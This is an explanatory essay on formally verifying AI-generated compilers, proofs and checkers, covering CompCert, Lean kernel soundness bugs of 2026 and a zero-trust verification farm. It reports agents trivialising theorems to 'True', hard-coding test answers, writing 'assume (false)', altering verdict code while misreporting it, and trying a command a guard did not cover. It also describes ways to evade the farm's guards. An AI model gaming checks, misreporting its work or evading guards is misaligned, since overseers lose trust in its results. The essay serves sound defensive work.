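- Line 1: the original changes only t. The next line overwrites t without reading it, so t is not live and the states still match.
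- Line 2: both programs compute a + 1 from the same a, so they now agree on t.
- Line 3: both return 4.

The proof of a real compiler pass covers every kind of instruction, not just three particular lines. It shows that whenever two states match and the original program takes a step, the new program can take steps with the same inputs and outputs, after which their states match again. If both languages are deterministic, the theorem follows by induction. Proofs for separate passes also combine, so the first version of CompCert could chain 14 passes.

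If line 1 were t := a / b, the original program would go wrong when b = 0, but the optimized program would return a + 1. The theorem allows this because it covers only programs that cannot go wrong.

### Verified compilers

There are four main ways to connect a proof to the machine code. All of them depend on the specification, the proof checker and the hardware being correct, and the table lists what else has to be correct for each.

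| Route | What somebody proves | What else must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Every successful compilation preserves behaviour | The language definitions, the parser, usually the assembler and linker, and the tools that built the compiler |
| Translation validation | One output preserves the behaviour of one input | The validator, unless somebody has verified it, and every step it does not cover |
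| Extraction | A function in a proof assistant has the required properties | The extraction tool, an ordinary compiler and its run-time library |
| Proof about the binary | The machine code has the required properties | The models of the processor, operating system and program loader |

CompCert originally took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, three-quarters of them proof. The code it compiled ran about 12 per cent slower than code compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's second optimization level. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes using CompCert for nuclear safety software, where the engineers avoid any CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

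CompCert's theorem covers compilation only as far as a data structure that represents assembly code. Unverified code prints this structure as text, and an ordinary assembler and linker turn the text into an executable. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists bugs found in the unverified part. One version of CompCert printed the instruction "and" where the data structure contained "nand", its negation. In another case, a routine for copying memory tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same, and CompCert emitted wrong code without warning on four processor families. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, avoids the printing step by generating machine code directly.

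In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in early 2026 for about $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. But *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* points out that nobody had proved it correct, and reports that it contains hard-coded values chosen to pass its tests.

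Within months, agents were also writing compilers with proofs. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents directed by one person to move CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve each version while keeping the correctness theorem. Across 29 test programs, compiled code took 11.7 per cent less time to run with the improved Lean version than with the original CompCert, and 2.3 per cent less with the improved Rocq version. Each version had only one trial, and the figures include differences that existed before the agent began.

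Nobody has to trust the agent's optimizations, since the theorem covers them, but the theorem's statement needs careful checking. In the first audit of the port, reviewers found 1,091 statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the files had still compiled. Wang and colleagues had other agents compare every statement with its Rocq original before the main work on the proofs began.

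### Checking each translation

In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct for all runs. A validator compares the source program with the output and accepts the output only if it can show that the source's behaviour is preserved. This treats the compiler as an untrusted generator. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. However, any validator will reject some correct translations.

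CompCert uses this method to decide which variables share the processor's few registers. Finding a good arrangement is hard but checking one is easy, so unverified code does the search and a verified checker tests the result. The checker rejects any arrangement in which two variables share a register when they are live at the same time and may hold different values.

Alive2 applies translation validation to LLVM, the software that optimizes code for many widely used compilers. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that it checks refinement, not equivalence, because compilers may change a program's meaning in permitted ways. Suppose a C program tests whether x + 1 > x, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. An optimizer may replace the test with "true". The two differ only at x = 2,147,483,647, where the addition overflows and the original's behaviour is undefined. Replacing "true" with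 the test would be wrong, because it would introduce undefined behaviour into a program that had none.

Alive2 has found many bugs in LLVM, but it is more suited to finding bugs than to guaranteeing that an optimization is correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain that it unrolls loops only up to a fixed bound to save time. If it unrolls a loop eight times, a hostile optimizer could introduce a bug that appears only on the ninth iteration. An untrusted AI optimizer therefore needs a validator that is sound for any number of iterations.

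*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler with such a validator. Claude Code wrote Axon and its proofs in 34 days. The compiler handles a small language similar to Fortran. Its basic translation has a full proof. Each optimization is unproved and instead returns new code with a certificate, which lists invariants of the old and new programs and equations between their variables. A verified checker tests the certificate. If the certificate fails, the compiler discards the optimization and keeps the previous code.

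One early optimization assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop sets it to two different constants. The checker rejected the certificate in those cases and accepted it in the others, so even a faulty optimization was safe to use. Later, Claude suggested a new rule for assigning registers that made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. Rinard adopted it without reading the code or changing a proof.

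The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and 4,500 lines of proof, while all the optimizations together have about 1,350 lines. That is a large checker for a few simple optimizations, but it stays the same when an agent rewrites them.

Testing still found that Axon had stored variables in register x18, which macOS reserves. The proofs could have missed this because the environment model described the processor but not the operating system's rules. Code that used x18 could therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail on a Mac.

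### Extraction from a proof assistant

Fang and Xiong's agent used extraction to translate its verified Rocq functions into C++. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the functions, but extraction usually has no proof of correctness. Even CompCert depends on extraction to translate its verified Rocq functions into OCaml.

Monniaux and Boulmé know of no error in Rocq's extraction tool that makes CompCert produce wrong code, but they show how programmers can misuse the tool. Suppose a programmer links a Rocq function f to OCaml code that adds one to a counter and returns the total. Rocq can prove that two calls to f with the same input give the same answer, because mathematical functions always do. But when the program runs, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2. An untrusted model could hide a fault in such a link, so people should forbid links to outside code or review every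 one.

The run-time library, which provides memory management and other basic services to the finished program, also needs to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that ran a verified version of zlib, a compression library, on many unusual inputs. The test exposed a buffer overflow, a common kind of security hole, in Lean's unverified run-time library.

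A verified compiler for the proof assistant's own language, such as CertiCoq for Rocq, would close part of this gap. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove one of CertiCoq's passes correct. The proof took about 96 hours and 7,800 lines. Claude used an existing proof for a closely related pass as a template. That proof was 5,300 lines long and had taken human experts several months.

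### Proofs about the binary

The most direct approach is to ignore the source code and prove the machine code correct. Then it doesn't matter whether the compiler is GCC, the one from Carlini's experiment or one written by a hostile model. The same method works for machine code that no compiler produced.

In October 2026 the security company Zellic and its collaborator V12 published a proof of this kind in Lean. Leip (2026) believes it is the first to cover a complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program, including the standard C library, glibc (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Even a simple program runs a lot of library code before its own begins. One glibc routine for comparing text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, whereas a simpler library's version for RISC-V has 14 and 4.

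The theorem is narrower than a claim that the program works on Linux, because it assumes one particular processor model and an operating system on which requests for memory never fail. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. If the program gets past that stage, the theorem specifies how it must end.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and proved safe. The theorem covers the RISC-V and x86 executables themselves, so GCC, the assembler and the linker are outside the trusted computing base. It guarantees that, in a model of a Linux process, no input can crash the executables, but not that they run JavaScript correctly.

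But the engine contains its own compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. That code does not exist when the proof is written, so the proof must cover everything the engine could generate. Ebner concludes that a proof about a binary does not replace compiler verification when the binary contains a compiler.

Errors in the environment model can still make the theorem misleading. Ebner's first environment model left out the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of instructions it expects to run. After the engine writes new code, it must ask Linux to clear old copies, but it did not handle a failed request, and the proof succeeded anyway. An agent based on a different AI model noticed that the cache was missing. Once the agents corrected the environment model, the proof failed until they fixed the engine.

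A binary proof applies to one exact sequence of bytes, and changing a line of source code can move many instructions to new addresses. Ebner's proofs refer to addresses by function name, so most of them remain valid when the code moves but doesn't otherwise change.

The guarantee also depends on the processor that runs the binary. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) had agents design a simple RISC-V processor and a verified compiler, and used automated logic solvers to check that descriptions of the processor's circuit were equivalent.

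### The "trusting trust" attack

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how to give a program a back door that does not appear in any source code.

1. An attacker changes the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes.
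3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler reinserts both changes each time it compiles a new version of itself.

This attack could defeat a verified compiler too. A compromised OCaml compiler could alter CompCert after Rocq had checked the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé think an extraction error is unlikely to pass all tests and still cause subtle faults, but their judgement covers only accidental errors. An untrusted model with access to the build tools might cause such a fault on purpose.

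David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, published in 2005, can detect the attack using a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the independent compiler.

1. Compile s with A to get A₁.
2. Compile s with T to get X. Its bytes will differ from A's, but it should behave the same way, because both came from s.
3. Compile s with X to get X₁.
4. Compare A₁ with X₁, bit by bit.

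If A corresponds to s, A and X perform the same translation, so A₁ and X₁ are identical. If A contains Thompson's back door, A₁ will contain it as well, but X₁ will not, unless T has the same back door. T may be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it compiles s correctly. T should not come from the same AI model as A, since one model could put the same back door in both. A match between A₁ and X₁ shows only that A corresponds to s, which may itself have faults.

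The comparison works only if compilation is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same bytes. Many builds are not reproducible because they include the date or a folder name in the output. When a build is reproducible, several groups can compile the program separately and compare results. This exposes tampering on any one group's computer, but not a back door in a compiler they all use.

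A proof about the binary covers any code the compiler inserted, so the artifact's guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the compiler. But the proof checker is also a compiled program, so people still need a trustworthy copy of it.

### Is this the program that was checked?

The simplest way to identify a checked program is with a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from all the bytes of a file. The checker publishes the file's hash, and the user's computer recalculates the hash before running the file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes its hash.

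Because a hostile generator writes the file, it could look for two programs with the same hash, send the harmless one to the checker and later substitute the other. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts with a 256-bit hash, but an ordinary computer can find one in seconds with MD5, an older hash function.

Ebner's proof needs a similar connection. The theorem is about a list of bytes inside Lean, and a separate program confirms that the list matches the executable exactly. The build is also reproducible, so other people can compile the source and compare the result.

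If the program runs on somebody else's computer, the user can't calculate the hash directly. With remote attestation, a security chip in that computer records the hash of each piece of software as it loads. The chip then signs the record together with a random number from the user, so the computer can't send an old record. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its secret key. Attestation establishes only what the computer loaded, and an attacker who exploits a memory error may change the program afterwards.

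A succinct cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output, even if the user does not trust the computer that ran it. To check the proof, the user also needs the program's identity, the input and the output.

Gabbay gives a small example of turning a calculation into something that can be checked. To establish that 2² = 4, the prover lists 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, with a pointer from each later line to the one it depends on. A list that contains only 2² = 4 fails the check because the step that leads to it is missing, even though the statement is true.

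SP1, a system that produces such proofs for RISC-V programs, turns each instruction into a set of arithmetic conditions. If the conditions are too weak, a cheat can prove a false result. For example, suppose a processor adds 8-bit numbers and wraps round after 255. The condition a + b = c + 256k, where k is 0 or 1, allows the correct answer for 200 + 100, which is c = 44 with k = 1. But without a further condition that c is less than 256, a cheat could choose k = 0 and claim that c = 300.

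The project *SP1 Lean* therefore aims to prove that SP1's conditions force each instruction to give the result specified by the official RISC-V model. The Ethereum Foundation notes that such proofs cover some of the conditions so far, and that they still rely on that model and on the tools that translate the model and the conditions into Lean.

A proof about an artifact can be combined with a cryptographic proof about a particular run. If the first shows that S(x, a(x)) holds for every permitted input x, and the second shows that y = a(x) for today's permitted input, then today's output y satisfies S. Producing the cryptographic proof takes far more computation than running the program, so the method suits a tax calculation better than a controller that must respond quickly.

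## Can the checker be fooled?

Every guarantee so far has the form "if the checker accepts, the artifact meets its specification". But the checker is a program, usually one of several in a chain, and a bug in any of them can make the chain report "verified" for a false claim.

### The programs behind a verdict

Verus, a verifier for Rust, uses a typical chain of steps. It translates a program and its specification into queries for an SMT solver called z3, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. In 2026, people found errors at every stage of such chains.

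- The parser turns text into data. drat-trim, a widely used checker for proofs about clauses, reads a number that starts with zero as octal, or base 8. Philipp gave it a formula in which variable 8 is true and variable 10 is false, with the second condition written as −010. drat-trim read that as −8, found a contradiction and certified a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable.
- The front end translates the program into queries. Philipp lists three bugs in one version of Verus that let an ordinary program "prove" a false statement. In each case the query that reaches z3 really is unsatisfiable, so a better solver would not help.
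- The solver answers the queries. Philipp asked z3 for a set B that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and makes B ∪ B a set of four elements. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but z3 answered that there was none.
- In a proof assistant, the kernel takes the solver's place. Both Rocq and Lean had kernel bugs in 2026.
- The run-time library can make a correct program misbehave. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the way Lean cut up pieces of text. It made the editor put tick marks beside a nonsensical proof, although the kernel's logic was not at fault. The security company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and Lean's developers have fixed it.
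- The reporting code prints the verdict. In one of Philipp's tests, somebody swapped the "accept" and "reject" exits of a verified checker. The altered checker still passed verification, and it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate.

### Why rare bugs become a practical problem

People who write honest proofs rarely run into bugs like these, because they have no reason to write −010 or to ask for the union of a set with itself. A generator rewarded for acceptance does have a reason to, because any accepted certificate earns the reward, even an invalid one.

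Suppose one attempt in a million triggers a soundness bug. A person who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering it. A model that makes ten million attempts during training is almost certain to trigger it, and training then makes similar attempts more likely. The problem is worst for specifications that no program can meet, because they have no valid proof and any accepted proof must exploit a bug.

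Models already take simpler shortcuts. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, whose model learned to write "assume (false)". This command makes Verus accept a falsehood as true, after which anything can be proved. In another system, AutoVerus, a filter rejected 12 per cent of the proposed proofs as unsafe.

Exploiting a kernel bug is much harder than writing "assume (false)". Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. He dismisses the apparent examples as publicity stunts. The danger of a model exploiting a kernel bug on its own is therefore still theoretical, but models have become very good at finding such bugs when people ask them to.

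The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to deceive the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

Researchers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In July, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in their kernel within a week.

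Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if a malicious program was running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The fix came out on 22 July.

The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

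According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan then reduced Kumar's files to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and Breitner reviewed it before they released it. The kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's front end makes that check, but a program can bypass the front end and send definitions straight to the kernel.

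Some people suggested closing off that route. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, thinks this would be a mistake, because an attacker could also write the compiled proof files directly. So the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

Kumar's proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel. But the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had since fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner's explanation is that models able to find such bugs had recently become available.

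According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar's stunt helped to launch his company, which uses a verified checker called Candle that he co-wrote. He was not trying to pass off a false theorem, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see the cheat. The two people in that article are betting against each other on whether, within a year, a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

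After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with a model specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Lean's developers fixed all of them. Nanoda had none of these bugs and would have rejected proofs that exploited them.

### Checking the proof again with other software

A second kernel helps only if the two do not have exploitable bugs at the same time. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of containing one on a given day. If the chances are independent, both contain one on 0.01 per cent of days. An attacker doesn't need the same bug in both kernels, because a single proof can exploit two different ones. Better tools for finding bugs also affect both kernels at once. If they let an attacker find an exploitable bug in each kernel half the time, and the chances are still independent, both fail a quarter of the time.

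Shared code weakens the protection further. The checker lean4lean copied its handling of these definitions from the official kernel, and it had the same bug.

The second kernel must also receive the right theorem. Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which might alter the theorem's statement or the checking software. Lean's developers therefore built a tool called comparator to check proofs from untrusted people or models. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes roughly the following process.

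1. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof. The generator supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits the files that their code can change.
3. It exports the results as plain data.
4. It confirms that the two theorems are the same, including every definition that their statements use. Otherwise the generator could redefine "sorted" and prove something easier.
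5. It confirms that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, usually the three standard ones. This catches "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom.
6. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, away from the solution's code, and through nanoda if the user has asked for that.

The first July bug could not get past comparator, but the second could because step 6 uses the official kernel. Adding an out-of-date nanoda did not help. Lean (2026) therefore advised anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update both. Comparator also depends on the sandbox, the operating system and the trusted person's statement of the theorem.

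#### Verified kernels

A more lasting remedy is to prove the checker itself correct, as Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did for proofs about clauses. A kernel for Lean is much harder to verify because Lean's logic is far richer.

Breitner began on 30 July with a different idea, in which the checker would justify each step in a simpler logic based on sets, so that every accepted proof came with its own evidence. Claude wrote a version that could handle a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner then had Claude write con-leche, a kernel with a single proof that covers every run.

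De Moura explains the theorem in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a way to interpret them all as statements about sets so that every accepted theorem is true. "False" is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that set theory is free of contradictions.

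The extra assurance does not make checking slower. When checking Mathlib, Con-leche executes about 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Claude wrote con-leche's proof and the official kernel checked it, so a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through. Other kernels can check the same proof, which reduces this risk. Second, Lean's compiler and run-time library, which turn con-leche into a running program, have not been proved correct. To guard against errors there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's.

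Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for comparing them.

The first famous test came the next month, when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November in 175,187 separate modules. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by that evening the whole proof had compiled and had passed through the official kernel module by module. Nanoda and con-leche had each accepted the full exported proof, nanoda in just under 28 minutes.

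Very large proofs can be hard to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory and a later one that succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

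#### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's kernel implements only a small logic. When a user defines a tree or a recursive function, software outside the kernel constructs it from simpler notions and proves that it behaves as it should. A bug in that software may make the construction fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq have rules for such definitions inside their kernels, and Paulson cites those rules as a source of soundness bugs in both.

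Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to check. These proofs take up a lot of memory, and as of 30 July Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. The bugs that Selsam found did not affect Nanoda, which is evidence against that view, although those bugs were found by deliberately searching for them.

The two approaches are compatible, since a system with a small kernel can also store complete proofs. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. A stored proof is useful when the generator is untrusted, because the user can move it to a clean computer and check it there without running any of the generator's code.

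### A verification farm that trusts no agent

Lean's developers have been repairing one checker and its surroundings. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, published in November 2026, tries to remove the need for trust from a whole verification chain. It starts from Verus's dependence on z3, a large program that has had dozens of soundness bugs. Its "farm" is a set of AI agents and rules for producing verified checkers, so that a solver's answer counts only if a checker accepts a certificate for it.

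#### How the farm works

A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications. For each type of certificate, agents write the specification in Isabelle, prove a checking method sound, and generate a slow reference checker from the proof. Other agents then write a fast checker in Rust and use Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. The two checkers have separate proofs and rely on different compilers. The certificate format for fixed-width integers and floating-point numbers has only the Isabelle checker.

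z3 does not normally produce certificates that these checkers can use, so the agents modified it. As with LRAT, the certificates include enough detail that the checker never has to search. Suppose z3 claims that these three conditions contradict each other:

2x + y ≤ 7, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2.

The certificate supplies the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. Doubling the second condition gives 2x ≥ 6, and adding the third gives 2x + y ≥ 8, which contradicts the first. The checker only has to multiply and add. If z3 can't justify a step, it writes a "hole", which always fails the check.

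A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. Philipp gave another solver, Sundance, a file that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction and supplied a correct proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. The farm's verified checker for clause proofs accepted the proof. To prevent this, the farm's SMT checkers read the original query themselves and require every assumption in the proof to still be in force.

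The farm has three further defences, all aimed at the agents.

- Frozen specifications: after review, the system blocks attempts by the agents doing the work to change a specification. An agent that finds a specification unworkable can report the problem, with evidence, but can't fix it.
- Trust manifests: each program comes with a list of everything the user still has to trust, such as parsers, unproved assumptions and the code that prints verdicts. A scanner compares the list with the program and reports any difference.
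- Independent gates: before the farm accepts any work, a separate agent rebuilds it from scratch and repeats every test. An agent's report about its own work counts for nothing.

People had to review about 2,500 lines of Isabelle specifications and a similar number in the Verus copies. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the checkers, and nobody reviewed those.

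#### What the farm certified

The fast checkers created a circularity, because Verus had used z3 to verify them. Philipp therefore had the farm certify every answer z3 gave during that verification. A separate validator confirmed that each query was correctly translated from Verus's last intermediate language.

The farm certified and validated all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the Isabelle checker for fixed-width numbers accepted the other 16. This took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had needed to verify the same packages. The 100 per cent success rate is little evidence of how the farm would do on other people's software, because 3,533 of the queries came from its own three checkers and the rest from small examples that Philipp or an agent had written.

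The validator's history is a reason to be wary of agents' tests. It failed four of its six independent reviews, although its own tests had all passed every time. In the fourth, a reviewer found that two parsers split a specially written name differently, so the farm would have reported a false query as both certified and validated. The agents fixed the parsers, then compared them on two million altered or random inputs and found no other disagreement.

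#### The red-team test

Philipp next asked autonomous agents to attack the farm. Their safety training led most of them to refuse or stop. One had already changed the code that prints the verdict, but reported that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted faults, with these results.

| Planted fault | Versions tried | Accepted before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False proof about clauses | 5 | 0 |
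| Fault in the translation into queries | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden command that switches off a check | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers rejected every false proof, including types that two unverified checkers had accepted. The surrounding tools had six gaps.

1. The guard on specifications blocked the agents' editing tools but not ordinary shell commands that changed the same files.
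2. The scanner missed a forbidden command in a file with an unusual extension.
3. It also missed one that was split over two lines.
4. Nothing detected empty or meaningless tests.
5. The farm did not require the translation validator to run. Agents ran it because their instructions told them to.
6. The manifest named the functions that print the verdict but did not fix their contents, so an agent could make them print "verified" for a rejected proof.

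Philipp repaired all six, and the farm then stopped every fault on the list. This is a weak test because the agents had the list when they wrote the repairs. The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could use a Python script to change a protected file and then update the record meant to reveal the change.

The agent in charge was cooperative, but when a guard refused to let it delete a leftover code branch, it tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover. A separate permission system blocked the command.

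#### Limits of the farm

Almost all the agents were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and the rest were other Claude models. If the model misunderstands a standard, the agent that writes the specification and the agent that reviews it may make the same mistake, even in separate conversations. The risk is smaller for proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them, but it is serious for specifications and for parsers that no person has read. Philipp suggests using a model from a second family for one agent in each such pair.

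Users of the farm also have to trust Verus's front end, despite the three bugs mentioned earlier. Philipp argues that those bugs do not undermine the farm's results, because every certificate the farm accepts must also pass a checker that does not involve Verus. The specifications require only that an accepted proof be valid, so they allow hidden behaviour that no checker would reject.

By comparing other people's tools with the verified checkers and other references, the farm found soundness defects in five solvers and in the three proof checkers mentioned in the first section. Philipp reported most of these on 18 November, and within three days the developers of the solvers z3 and clasp had fixed several.

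### Bugs outside the proved code

A sound checker provides no guarantee about code it wasn't used to check. An example is lean-zip, the verified compression library described earlier. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a library verified in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack it. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or deliberately damaged inputs. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library more than 105 million times.

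They found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive for a compression library. They found two bugs elsewhere.

The first was the overflow in Lean's run-time library. To store n bytes, the library reserved n + 24 bytes, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the library reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time and could have affected any program that stored data this way.

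The second was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

#### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

It is not always clear which code has been proved. Cryspen sells verified cryptographic software. In February 2026, Symbolic Software, another company in the same field, published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. The most serious involved a 32-bit message counter. The encryption needs a different number for each message, but after about 4.3 billion messages the counter returned to zero and began repeating numbers, which can let an attacker forge or read messages.

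Cryspen replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". It attributed one fault to fallback code for certain processors and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. It also accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* objects that the reply left out the counter and three other vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software also says Cryspen closed the fixes it had proposed and later adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive.

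Symbolic Software then reviewed the verified code and reported three errors in Cryspen's version of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One was in the specification's formula for expanding a compressed number x, which should give 3329x/2^d rounded to the nearest whole number. For x = 1 and d = 1, the right answer is 1,665, but the specification gave 2,496. The second was a missing step in the specification for encryption. The program itself was correct in both cases.

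The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. A proof checker would have rejected it. But according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings skipped the slowest proofs by default, and none of its automated tests enabled them. Cryspen's documentation still listed the file as fully verified.

Cryspen's reply is defensible if read narrowly, because Symbolic Software's three later findings were errors in specifications and proofs, and Symbolic Software did not show that any of them made the program give a wrong answer. But if Symbolic Software's account of the build settings is right, the checker had never run on some of the proofs that Cryspen's documentation listed as complete, so those proofs had not fooled it.

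## Who checks that the specification says what was meant?

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement captures what people wanted from the program, so even a sound checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, considers this mistake far more likely than a theorem prover accepting a false result because of a bug.

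### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone asks a generator for a program that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but a program could still return a list of zeros. Requiring the same values to appear in both lists is not enough either, because a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. The specification must require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both. For [2, 1, 2], the only sorted permutation is [1, 2, 2].

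"Sorted" and "a permutation of the input" together determine the output, but they don't constrain anything else about the program. It could try every arrangement of the list until it finds a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. The program could also use up all the computer's memory or, if the programming language gives it network access, send a copy of the list to a stranger. To rule these out, people need further conditions and an environment model that includes time, memory and the network.

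### Four faults

The sorting specification without the permutation condition is too weak, and AI-written specifications often have the same fault. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the shortest list in a collection S. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from S. For S = {[1, 2], [3]}, it would accept [9]. *VERINA* (2025), which introduced the Verina tasks, describes a program that stores a number's digits in reverse order. The model's specification did not forbid leading zeros, so it accepted [2, 1, 0], or 012, where the answer should be [2, 1]. People can also leave a whole component out of a specification, as happened with lean-zip's archive reader. A specification that is too strong causes less harm, because a correct program then fails verification and somebody notices.

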